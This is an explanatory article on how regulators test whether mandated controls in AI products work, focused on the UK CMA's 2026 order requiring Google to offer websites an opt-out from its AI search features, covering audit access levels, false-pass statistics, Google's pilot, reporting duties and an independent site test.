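# How regulators test whether mandated controls in deployed AI products work

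## What it takes to verify a mandated control

A mandated control is a feature that a law, order or settlement requires a company to build into its product. Some controls are settings for outsiders, such as a switch that lets website owners keep their articles out of AI-written search answers. Others change how the company's own system behaves, such as a correction to an advertising algorithm that showed housing ads unevenly to different groups, or a check that the driver of a partly automated car is watching the road. The product is usually in wide use by the time a control is required, and people keep using it while the company builds the control.

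An authority that orders a control, such as a competition regulator, a road-safety agency or a court, must then find out whether it works. Its officials did not build the product and can see little of how it works inside. The company designs the control, records what it does and often runs the first trial. Medicines regulators work under a similar arrangement, but AI products add further difficulties because the same question can produce a different answer each time and the developer keeps changing the system.

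### Five claims behind "it works"

When a company reports that a control works, it may mean only that the control exists. An official can easily confirm that it exists by logging in, finding the setting and taking a screenshot.

Verifying a control also means checking that it works as labeled. For example, the owner of a news site might opt out of grounding, which means retrieving web content at the time of a query and using it to build an AI answer. A tester can ask questions that the site's articles answer and compare the results with the opt-out switch off and then on. If the link to the site disappears, the switch has some effect, but the search engine may still be retrieving the article and only leaving out the link. The two cases look the same on the screen, so someone has to read the retrieval logs to tell them apart.

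Verification also has to establish coverage, meaning that the control applies to every product and user the order names. AI developers run many versions of a system at once, including previews for partners and variants for single customers, so an auditor can be right about the flagship but miss a worse version. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this error "portfolio blindness" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verifying coverage starts with a complete inventory of products, versions and user groups, followed by tests that sample from all of them.

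A control that worked in March may also have stopped working by May. The same paper calls this configuration drift. The developer swaps a filter, adds a retrieval source or routes some users to another model, and the product's behaviour changes even though the underlying model has not. These changes can disable a control without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so showing that a control still works takes a record of changes and tests repeated after each one.

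The hardest claim to check is probably that using the control brings no penalty. If a news site opts out and then loses visitors, the search engine may have demoted it, or its news may have been less interesting. To tell which, a tester needs similar sites that did not opt out, some months of traffic data and, ideally, the ranking data. The comparison can still mislead because of a selection effect, meaning that the sites that opt out differ from those that do not. For example, a newspaper with loyal subscribers can risk opting out more easily than one that relies on search traffic. The best way to avoid this problem is to take a group of willing sites, switch the control on for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves.

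One legal text can contain all five claims. In June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let websites withhold content from its AI features. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires the controls to be "effective", but sets no numerical standard for this. The controls must also apply across Google's AI services and evolve with them, and using them must not lower a website's ranking in ordinary search.

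### Who holds the evidence

The company knows far more than the authority about how its product behaves and how it was tested, which economists call information asymmetry. In the case of the driver-attention check, the carmaker's servers hold the logs of how often the warning sounded on real roads. Its engineers can read the code, and would know if the check relaxed below a certain speed. The carmaker can also see from its user data which owners have which software and how they respond to the warning. A safety agency that buys a car and drives it learns only about that car.

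The effect of test conditions is easy to overlook. Whoever arranges a vehicle demonstration chooses the road, the lighting and the driver, and each choice can make the result look better even when every reported figure is accurate. Some products also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did.

Giving an outside evaluator access does not remove the information asymmetry if the evaluator cannot pass on what it saw. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, on the ground that it could help other developers. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full text, Anthropic's UK head refused in a letter of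 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

### From the company's word to the authority's own eyes

An authority has roughly four ways to check whether a mandated control works, and they differ mainly in how much of the company's evidence the checker can reach. A single UK statute, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, provides for most of them and so serves as an example here. Under the Act, the CMA can impose binding rules, called conduct requirements, on a company it has designated as having "strategic market status", which means entrenched power in a digital market.

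The weakest check is the compliance report, the company's own periodic account of how it has met its obligations. Under section 84 of the Act, the report sets out how far a "nominated officer", one of the company's senior managers, considers that the company has complied. The CMA therefore receives an insider's opinion, though from a named person, and can direct the company to add other information.

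The next step is to test the product from outside, through its public version. Auditors call this black-box access, meaning that they choose the inputs and see only the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reasonably treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. Anyone can query an AI system repeatedly, and the answers are evidence about the system itself, whereas a document is only evidence about what someone wrote. Some months earlier, Casper, Kolt and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more access than this. There are too many possible inputs to cover, and an auditor cannot examine a filter separately from the system around it. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the flaw.

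The point about filters matters most for mandated controls, because these controls are often filters. Outside tests provide only weak confirmation that a control works, but a single failure on the live product refutes the claim that it always works, whatever the company's documents show.

A monitor, meaning any independent person or body that checks a company's compliance for an authority or a court, can see more. In European and UK competition cases it is often a monitoring trustee, such as the one that watched Google's changes to the Chrome browser. The 2024 Act has a variant, the skilled person report, which an independent expert writes for the CMA. Under section 79 the CMA can appoint the expert itself, or have the company appoint one whom the CMA has first approved in writing, along with the terms, and it can make the company pay. The company must give the expert whatever help the report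 reasonably requires, including access to staff, equipment and information.

How much a monitor finds depends on time and depth as well as independence. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI developers in four levels, and although they had safety risks in mind rather than regulators' orders, the limits they describe carry over:

| Level | What the auditor gets | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
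| 1 | A few weeks or months of querying, some internal documents | Gaps between the documents and actual practice |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | Problems in whatever the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
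| 4 | Continuous verification, down to the hardware | Wholly new methods of evasion |

At level 2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, which lets them catch a company that reported only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1 and $1 million or more for level 2. In January 2026, they judged level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

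Inspection by the authority itself gives the strongest access, at least on paper. Under section 69 of the Act, the CMA can require a company to perform a specified test or to vary its usual conduct towards some of its users. The second power is in effect a power to order an experiment. Under section 71, CMA staff may observe a test, on the company's premises or remotely, only where the CMA considers that the company has already failed to comply with an information notice or to assist a skilled person. The CMA can enter and search premises only in a formal breach investigation. None of these powers of access extends to premises, equipment or people outside the United Kingdom, so they miss much of a company whose engineers mostly work in California, although the CMA can demand information that the company stores abroad.

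### Pilots and compliance tests

A pilot is a trial of a control with a limited group of real users or customers before general release. Companies run pilots to find faults and to learn whether people understand the control. They can change the control halfway through, drop a difficult participant or stop once they are satisfied, all of which is sensible in product development.

In a full compliance test, the tester starts from the legal text, examines the version the company has released, and samples from all the products and users the order covers. The measure and the pass mark must be set before the results come in, or the company can choose whichever measure gave a good result.

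A successful pilot can show that a control exists and that it had some effect for the people who took part. It provides almost no evidence about coverage, and it ends before most updates arrive. It is also poor evidence about penalties, because a drop in ranking may take months to show and the company knows who is in the group. Participants who volunteer may also be more technically able than others, or on better terms with the company, and a setting they manage easily may be too hard for a small website with no engineer.

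An authority can avoid some of these problems by designing its own trial. Schedule 9 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* provides for "implementation trials", in which the CMA imposes a remedy on a trial basis to assess its likely effectiveness. Before starting, the CMA must publish the measure's last day and how it intends to assess the effect, and must give the companies concerned at least 15 days to comment on a draft. The provision applies to market investigations, a separate procedure from conduct requirements, but it lets outsiders read the method in advance, which a company's pilot usually does not.

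### The arithmetic of a false pass

A false pass is a test result that indicates that a control works when it does not. Small tests easily produce false passes, even when everyone involved is honest.

A control that fails 2% of the time can still get a perfect score on a 50-trial test. If the trials are independent, the chance of this is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

The calculation can also show which failure rates remain plausible after a test with no failures. If the unknown failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which that chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

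| Random trials, no failures | Chance of this result if the control fails 2% of the time | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 100 | 13% | 3% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

Three hundred trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is under 1%, while fifty support only a claim of under 6%. Whether either is good enough depends on the control. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable in an opt-out but alarming in a check on drivers.

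Drug regulators have long used the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a tester spreads 300 clean trials evenly over ten products, each product has had only 30, and the bound for any one of them is 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a report lists zero events. If a tester notices only half of the failures that occur, 300 clean trials support a bound no lower than 2%.

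The bound assumes random trials and is meaningless if the company chose them. Suppose a search engine honours opt-outs on its main results page but ignores them in its voice assistant, which handles a fifth of all queries, so the true failure rate is 20%. Twenty queries drawn at random would expose the fault with a probability of about 99%. But if the company takes all 300 of its trials from the main results page, every one will succeed. They would also all succeed if the assistant handled half or nine-tenths of queries, so the result carries no information about the true failure rate. The formula assumes that each trial has a chance p of failing, but for these trials that chance is zero. The company need not be dishonest, as its staff may simply have tested the page for which they built the control.

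Choosing which results to report is similarly misleading. For the control that fails 2% of the time, each batch of 50 trials has a 36% chance of showing no failures. A company that runs five batches has about a 90% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it can report that batch and leave out the rest.

An authority can block both routes by fixing the number of trials beforehand, drawing them itself at random from a full list of products and users, and requiring the company to report every result. It still has to get the full list from the company. For audits at the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among their safeguards against selective disclosure.

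## Google's AI search opt-out and its pilot

Google's search engine increasingly answers questions itself. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries on the standard results page. AI Mode gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. Discover, Google's mobile feed of articles, also has AI features. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google put the number of monthly AI Overviews users at more than 2.5 billion in June 2026.

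Publishers object that readers who get the answer on Google's page have less reason to visit the site that supplied it. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade press, reports a Pew Research Center finding that 8% of users clicked an ordinary result when an AI Overview appeared, compared with 15% when none did. Some of that gap may be due to differences in the questions, since Google shows AI Overviews more often for some kinds of question than for others.

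Publishers also had no setting for opting out of Google's AI search features alone. The same crawler, Googlebot, collected pages for both ordinary search and the AI features. A site could leave Google search completely, restrict its snippets (the short extracts shown with search results), or use Google-Extended, an existing setting that covers the training of Google's Gemini models.

### From designation to order

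The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search on 10 October 2025. About 90% of UK searches go through Google, according to the law firm Muckle LLP. On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened a consultation on a conduct requirement for publishers' content. Google replied the same day, in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, that it was "exploring" an opt-out, and warned against controls that would make search fragmented or confusing. By March it was developing one. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA cited this development work as a sign that the controls would not be very onerous to build.

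Google opposed letting publishers withhold single pages, arguing that it would have to crawl sites repeatedly, which would burden everyone. Two publishers replied that a tag in the page would be enough, like those Google already supports for other purposes, and the CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling. Google also opposed a control over fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected material. Publishers feared that without this control, Google could fine-tune on the articles it was no longer allowed to use for grounding. In later talks, Google accepted that both controls were feasible, although it could not remove content its models had already been trained on.

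Many publishers wanted a more drastic change, with separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could admit one and block the other. The CMA judged this comparably effective but more expensive. It also pointed out that Google could still pass pages between the two systems internally, so someone would have to monitor Google's systems either way. But separate crawlers would at least have left a trace in publishers' own server logs, whereas Google holds nearly all the evidence of whether it obeys a setting inside its own product.

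### What Google must provide

The requirement of 3 June 2026 defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a plumber with a website has the same rights as a national newspaper. The duties on controls, data and attribution apply to AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. The ban on penalties also applies outside the UK, because the CMA recognised that publishers might fear Google demoting them in other countries.

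The controls must cover both training and grounding. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* set out how it expects Google to divide the work between two settings:

| Use of the publisher's content | Setting | Smallest unit a publisher can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning of AI models, inside and outside search | Google-Extended | Not specified |
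| Grounding outside search, as in the Gemini assistant | Google-Extended | Not specified |
| Grounding inside search, as in AI Overviews and AI Mode | A new control | A directory from 3 December 2026, a single page from 3 March 2027 |

Google's models can still lawfully contain content from sites that have opted out. Google does not have to remove what a model has already learned. It may also take opted-out articles from open-source datasets that obtained them legally, though it may not knowingly pay a third party to crawl an opted-out site. Many publishers objected to the dataset exception, some because the legality of such datasets is disputed. Testers therefore cannot prove a breach just by showing that a model can still recite an opted-out article.

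Google must also supply data through a common platform such as Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Each publisher should see its impressions (how often its content appeared in an AI feature), clicks, and click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). These figures must be separate from those for ordinary search. Google must also let publishers identify visitors who came from AI features, so they can use their own analytics to see whether those visitors read on or leave at once. The CMA preferred this to asking Google for a measure of click quality, reasoning that publishers would trust their own assessment more.

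Google must take "reasonable steps" to credit sources clearly and accurately and to give readers a way to reach them. The draft notes had referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA dropped that phrase because identifying those sources is technically difficult, and the final wording is easier to comply with but harder to test.

Under the no-penalty rule, Google may not introduce or keep a ranking signal whose purpose is to demote sites for opting out, and those sites should keep features such as snippets in ordinary results. But the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to control every indirect effect on its rankings. A site could therefore fall in the ordinary results after opting out without Google having broken the rule, and the site's traffic figures would not show whether the demotion was deliberate.

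The CMA brought everything except page-level control into force after six months, on 3 December 2026. Page-level control, for which Google had told the CMA it needed nine months, follows on 3 March 2027. The CMA's one-page guide for publishers, *The publisher conduct requirement*, gives the same timetable. Some press reports, including 陳's, mistakenly applied the nine-month deadline to every adjustment. The requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

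### How the switch works

Google's new control is a setting in Search Console. According to the help page, *Search generative AI control*, a site owner can include the site in AI search features, exclude it, or have part of the site inherit the choice made for the whole. Sites are included unless their owners change the setting.

A single setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, so a publisher cannot leave AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, which have the most prominent position. Several consultation respondents had asked for separate controls for each feature. The CMA accepted that these could work, but thought they might be more onerous and that the extra complexity could make it harder for publishers to choose well. Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association has since made the same complaint, telling the trade publication Digiday that a publisher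 must leave "all these different features, or none of them" (Digiday's reporting is summarised in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

When a site opts out, its links and text disappear from these features, and it loses the visits they brought. The AI answer still appears, built from other sites, and its content may be similar. Google may also keep using the site's text to help ordinary search interpret queries and pages. The opt-out doesn't affect training, so a publisher that wants to withhold its content from all of Google's AI must also set Google-Extended. Exclusion usually takes a day or two, and sometimes longer, because copies of the content remain in Google's systems. A tester who checks the same day may mistake this delay for a failure.

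A setting for part of a site overrides the setting for the whole site. Search Console divides websites into "properties", which can be a whole domain, a subdomain, or everything under a particular address, such as a newspaper's recipe folder. A property without its own setting inherits the setting of the closest property above it that has one. If the newspaper excludes its whole domain and then sets the recipe folder to "include", the recipes return to AI answers. So does a cake folder inside the recipe folder, because it inherits the recipe folder's setting. Later changes to the whole domain's setting don't affect either folder.

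This gives publishers the directory-level choice that the CMA ordered, but it also allows mistakes, because a property defined by an address covers only the addresses that begin with exactly that address. An owner who excludes the version of a site that begins with "https" and "www" has not excluded the version without "www". Most sites redirect visitors to a single version, which limits the effect of this mistake, and a setting for the whole domain avoids it.

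The narrower setting overrides the broader one even when someone else made it. A contractor who manages the recipe folder can put it back into AI answers after head office has excluded the whole domain. In October, Google added to its help page that the owner of the top-level domain sees a notification when this happens, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*. The top-level setting is therefore poor evidence of which pages the publisher has withheld, and anyone checking compliance also needs the settings of every property beneath it.

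### The pilot

Google began testing the control on 3 June, the day the CMA imposed the requirement. Google gave access to "a subset of website owners in the UK" and promised thorough testing before a worldwide release. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* reports that the control took effect on 17 June, when only UK sites had it.

The test soon spread abroad. By 23 June, site owners in the United States and Switzerland could see the new report on AI impressions, according to Search Engine Roundtable. In early July, some American owners also found the switch, and one had it for "a handful of properties today but not all", according to the site's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites*. At the end of July, Google's help page still described a test with a subset of owners. The switch reached all websites worldwide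 on 31 August, according to a Google note quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026).

The opt-out's patchy arrival in July looks like a staged release, in which a company turns a feature on for more and more accounts and watches for faults, rather than a trial with a recruited panel of publishers. Google may have formed the June group in the UK differently, but it has not explained how.

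Google chose the pilot's participants. The number of sites and the criteria for selecting them do not appear in Google's announcement, its help page or the CMA's 46-page decision. It is also not public whether site owners could apply, or whether the group included small sites as well as large publishers. The CMA discussed Google's plans with the company and held roundtables with other interested parties before issuing the order. It also promised "direct oversight" of how Google developed the measures, but it does not say it helped choose who would test them.

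Neither Google nor the CMA has published results from the pilot, so outsiders do not know how many sites opted out, whether their pages stayed out of AI answers, what happened to their traffic in ordinary search, or which faults Google found and fixed. The CMA may know more, since it was in contact with Google throughout and can demand information. By the time of the worldwide release, the CMA had added only the short summary for publishers to its public page on the requirement, *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

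Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell how much a successful pilot would prove. Both the number and the mix of sites matter. If most participants had one domain and one setting, the pilot barely tested the inheritance rules, which are probably where a large publisher with many sections and several administrators would have trouble. Participants could report such problems through a feedback form, although Google warned that it generally could not act on individual submissions.

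### Choosing without click data

Participants also lacked data on clicks, the figure they most needed. The reports that accompanied the switch showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, which pages appeared, and in which countries, on which devices and on which dates. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) raised the possibility of further metrics.

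Impressions are a poor measure of what a publisher would lose by opting out. A newspaper whose articles appeared 100,000 times in AI answers last month might have gained 200 visits from them or 5,000. With 200, it could opt out and lose almost nothing, but with 5,000 it could lose real advertising income. The CMA says engagement data, including clicks, should allow publishers "to take informed decisions" about the controls. But the duty to supply the data took effect six months after the pilot began, so the entire pilot ran without it. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google still had nothing to announce a month before the deadline.

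Many publishers waited to use the controls. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the product-review site Trusted Reviews, told Digiday. He said publishers did not want to switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail stressed the need to be where readers are. The Economist Group had not tested the controls either, and its head of generative AI, Josh Muncke, wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". Abu-Fadel relays the views of only five people in the industry, and "everyone" is one executive's impression. Still, commercial publishers had little apparent reason to act differently.

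A trial under these conditions can still test the mechanism. If a few hundred sites of different kinds opt out for any reason, Google can check whether their pages disappear from AI answers and whether the folder settings work. It can learn much less about whether publishers want the control or what they lose by using it.

The CMA plans to treat usage of the control as a measure of whether publishers can engage with it meaningfully, but low usage has too many possible explanations to show that they can't. Publishers may like the traffic from AI answers, or may not know how much they get. Others may want to leave AI Mode but not AI Overviews, fear that opting out will lower their ranking despite the rule against this, or never have heard of the control. The CMA also intends to gather information from publishers directly, which could distinguish between these explanations if it asks both those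 who opted out and those who didn't.

Low take-up also makes any effect on traffic hard to measure. Suppose Google had offered the switch to 1,000 randomly chosen sites and withheld it from 1,000 others, and that 2% of the first group opted out. If each site that opted out lost 10% of its search traffic, the group's average traffic would fall by 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2%. Ordinary fluctuations in the news could easily hide a change that small. Comparing the 20 sites that opted out with the other 980 would be biased by the selection effect, since sites that opt out without click data probably have little to lose from AI search or object to it on principle.

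### What the click data added

Google began providing data on clicks and click-through rates to sites worldwide on 1 December, two days before the UK deadline (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). Dicker had expected the data just before Black Friday and had warned that publishers would be reluctant to experiment with their visibility at such an important time for sales. It arrived four days after Black Friday, but still before Christmas.

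Google presented the figures favourably, announcing that 50% of sites with daily impressions in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate from those features than from search overall. The other half therefore have an equal or lower rate. The comparison also excludes sites that rarely appear in AI answers, and a click-through rate does not show how many readers got what they needed from an AI answer without clicking.

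Early checks by outsiders disagree. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, looked at sites that he describes as an unfair sample of the web. On most of them, the click-through rate from AI features in search was lower than the site's overall rate. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, found on 6 December that AI features had the higher rate on most of his marketing agency's client sites, which belong to small businesses. Both men looked at the sites they had access to. News sites and local businesses may well differ, because an AI summary can replace a news story more easily than it can replace a visit to a roofer.

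Wilson-Beales distinguishes between traffic that is exposed and traffic that is lost, which is probably the most useful point in his analysis for a publisher weighing the opt-out. If a site gets 12,000 clicks a month from AI features, all 12,000 are exposed, because opting out ends them. Some of those readers would reach the site through ordinary results instead. If 3,000 did, the net loss would be 9,000. Opting out might also win back readers who had been stopping at the AI answer. The new report shows the 12,000 clicks but cannot show the other numbers, because the publisher has not opted out. A publisher can learn them only by opting out for a while, perhaps with one folder, and measuring how traffic changes.

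The effect of opting out also depends on what other publishers do. If one newspaper withdraws its report of an election, Google can build the AI answer from a dozen others, and few readers will look for the missing one. If most newspapers withdrew, the answer would get worse or disappear, and many more readers might return to the ordinary links. A pilot in which a handful of sites opt out measures only the effect of isolated withdrawals, while publishers hoping to bargain with Google are more interested in what would happen if most withdrew.

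### Deals over the opt-out

The CMA wants the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position with Google, since a publisher that can withhold its articles has something to sell. Deals between publishers and Google are among the outcomes the CMA will monitor. Its notes therefore allow Google to promote the benefits of staying in AI search and to negotiate an agreement with a publisher about that publisher's "use of the controls", which in effect lets the publisher sell its right to opt out.

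Within five weeks of the order, the trade publication Press Gazette reported that new Google deals meant publishers could not opt out of AI indexing (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*). The CMA's view is that such agreements do not break the rule that Google must not seek to prevent publishers from using the controls.

There is a reasonable case for that reading, because a right that its holder can never trade is worth less in a negotiation, and a publisher might sensibly prefer a guaranteed payment to an uncertain gain in traffic. But the permission is hard to reconcile with the legal basis for the controls. The CMA imposed them under a power to stop Google "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine, and a payment for staying in is an incentive. The publisher also negotiates with a company that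 handles about 90% of UK searches, and the CMA acknowledges this imbalance. For this reason, some respondents had asked the CMA to speed up work on fair payment terms, and it replied that it would bring forward further measures if needed.

David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers concerned with AI standards, suspects that Google would rather not pay publishers at all and wants to send them just enough traffic that they stay in voluntarily. Google has recently made the links in AI Overviews and AI Mode more prominent. This fits his account, but Google may also have done it simply to improve the product or to meet the attribution duty.

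Deals also make the number of opt-outs harder to interpret, because the usage data doesn't distinguish a publisher under contract to stay in from one that examined its clicks and decided to stay. If Google signs mainly large publishers, those still free to leave will mostly be smaller sites, and their behaviour will reveal little about the large ones. The CMA would need to know which publishers have agreed not to opt out, and what they received in return.

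## How the opt-out is checked and what a test could show

Google must send the CMA a compliance report twice in the first year and annually after that, with figures on how many publishers use each control and how many pages or sites they have withheld. The CMA can also question publishers and demand documents. But its routine check depends on tests that Google designs and runs, and several publishers wanted an independent auditor to check first.

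### What Google must report

Google's reporting duties began six months before the controls became compulsory. The CMA expected a written plan from Google within a month of the June order, covering its internal policies, how it would monitor and enforce them technically, and who would oversee the work. Google also had a month to name its nominated officer. The CMA expects this officer to disclose any compliance problem as soon as practicable, without waiting for the next report. The CMA's decision does not require Google to publish the plan.

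The CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* sets the timetable for the reports:

| Period covered | Report due | Time in force during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June to 3 December 2026 | 3 January 2027 | One day, without page-level control |
| 4 December 2026 to 3 June 2027 | 3 July 2027 | Six months, with page-level control for the last three |
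| 4 June 2027 to 3 June 2028 | 3 July 2028 | The whole year |

The January report will therefore mostly describe preparations, and the first with much evidence from ordinary use is due in July 2027. Later reports are far apart, so if the control broke in mid-June 2027, the fault might not appear in a routine report until July 2028. The nominated officer should tell the CMA sooner, but can only pass on faults that Google has noticed.

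Each report must explain how far the officer thinks Google has complied, with enough data and internal documents for the CMA to verify that assessment. Google must also describe what it did to make sure each control works as intended, "for example through adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make the control fail. An engineer might rephrase a question fifty times to see whether an AI answer ever repeats an opted-out article. But adversarial testing is only an example, and the notice sets no minimum number of queries or maximum failure rate, so Google could run a much easier test and report that instead.

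The notice also leaves a gap in what Google must report about test results. Google must give the methods and results of any internal or external audit of its compliance, but for its checks that the controls work, it only has to explain the steps it took. It could perhaps mention a test briefly and leave out an awkward result, as long as it did not call the test an audit. That would be hard to reconcile with its general duty to let the CMA verify compliance. The CMA can also amend the notice, and a simple amendment would require a log of every test, including the failures.

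The report must also cover third-party complaints and how Google investigated them, as well as the steps Google took to avoid penalising publishers and to avoid obtaining withheld articles from other sources. The nominated officer must declare that they took reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the report is complete and accurate. This makes a named person responsible for asking questions, though that person will probably rely on answers from the engineers who built the control.

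Publishers will see less than the CMA does. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of each report, and will specify its scope later. The published version may or may not include the failure rates from Google's tests.

### The dispute over an independent audit

Several respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted an independent baseline audit, followed by continuing outside scrutiny. They included the *Financial Times*, the *Daily Mail*'s owner DMG Media, several trade bodies and Cloudflare, which provides websites with network services, including tools for blocking crawlers. Google called a third-party audit inefficient and disproportionate. It also objected to reporting every six months, and argued that its internal processes and governance should be enough to demonstrate compliance.

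The CMA kept the six-monthly reports for the first year but declined to order the audit. It decided that an initial skilled person report, written by an independent expert, was unnecessary given Google's plan and reports. It can still commission one later if it has concerns about compliance.

Google's complaint about cost is weak. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with partial access to a developer's internal systems costs $1 million or more, which is little for Google, and the CMA thought compliance costs were likely to be small relative to the benefits. Google's proposed alternative, good internal governance, is also a poor substitute, because the opt-out can still fail even when someone at Google is responsible for it.

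A better argument against a baseline audit is that it would soon be out of date. An audit on 3 December would have missed page-level control, which arrives in March. Google also changes its search engine constantly, and two weeks before the CMA's order it announced new AI features, including AI agents. Internal monitoring can run every day, whereas an auditor visits occasionally. But these are mainly reasons to audit later, or more than once, and to have the auditor examine the daily monitoring too.

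The publishers' stronger argument for an audit is that some failures produce no complaints. Suppose Google removes an opted-out newspaper's links from AI answers but still uses its articles to write them. The newspaper sees its AI impressions fall to zero and concludes that the control works. Google may not notice either, if its tests only look for links. The CMA plans to send in a skilled person when it has concerns, but in this case nobody would have raised any. The publishers also said an audit would build confidence, which is a weaker argument because a superficial audit can do that too.

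The CMA could demand the retrieval logs without using an auditor if it has staff who can interpret them. Otherwise, a narrow skilled person report in spring 2027 would meet most of the objections on both sides. Page-level control should be running by then. The skilled person could draw a random sample of opted-out pages and check whether Google's systems had retrieved them for AI answers. The CMA would also have to decide whether to choose the skilled person itself, since one chosen and paid by Google might have reason to be lenient.

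### What separate crawlers would have shown

Some respondents who wanted separate crawlers for search and AI argued that these would make it easier to check what Google does. A newspaper's server records a visit from Googlebot whether or not Google uses the article in AI answers, because Google also needs a copy for ordinary search. The newspaper therefore cannot tell from the record whether the opt-out works. With separate crawlers, it could block the AI crawler and check its own records to see whether that crawler visited anyway.

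The CMA is right to object that Google could still pass pages from one system to the other internally. A server record shows who collected a page, but not what happened to it afterwards.

The CMA also concluded that monitoring an opt-out would not be materially more complex than monitoring separate crawlers. This is less convincing, because separate crawlers would let every publisher check one step without Google's help. They might also make accidental leaks less likely. If the AI systems held only pages from the AI crawler, they would not have a blocked article unless someone copied it across. A shared collection already contains the article, so a filter has to exclude it every time.

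The CMA preferred the opt-out to a second crawler mainly because of cost. According to figures the CMA cites, Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its other crawlers. A second crawler on Googlebot's scale would therefore be a far bigger undertaking than the extra crawlers Google already runs. A couple of publishers said a second crawler would not materially increase the load on their servers. The CMA answered that even small costs become large when multiplied across all the sites in Google's index.

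### One site opts out for 28 days

Evidence gathered outside Google can matter a good deal. In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta declined to order an AI opt-out for publishers, citing a lack of evidence. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that he had heard no testimony from publishers.

Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search, has since tried the new control on his own site, and describes opting out for 28 days in *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026). The site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of all its impressions in Google search. They fell to zero within an hour of the opt-out and returned almost as fast when he opted back in. In one search he illustrates, the site's three links disappeared from the AI answer while its ordinary result stayed in first place.

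This is good evidence that the switch removed one site's links. It doesn't show whether Google stopped using the site's text, because impressions count only the links that Google displays.

Google did not yet report AI clicks separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing total clicks with the control on and off. He calculated a click-through rate of about 0.9% for AI features, with a reasonable range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. AI features made up 10% of impressions, so their share of clicks would be roughly 0.10 × 0.9 / 0.4, or 22.5%. Shepard's figure is 21%, and the difference is probably due to rounding. His range of click-through rates gives a share of 17.5% to 27.5%.

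The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the site is small. If it had 750 AI impressions a day, it had about 7,500 total impressions and 30 clicks a day, or 840 clicks in 28 days. Two periods with totals of that size can easily differ by 80 clicks, or about 10%, by chance. The 21% drop is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Shepard also had no comparison site, so a seasonal change or an update to Google's rankings could explain part of the drop.

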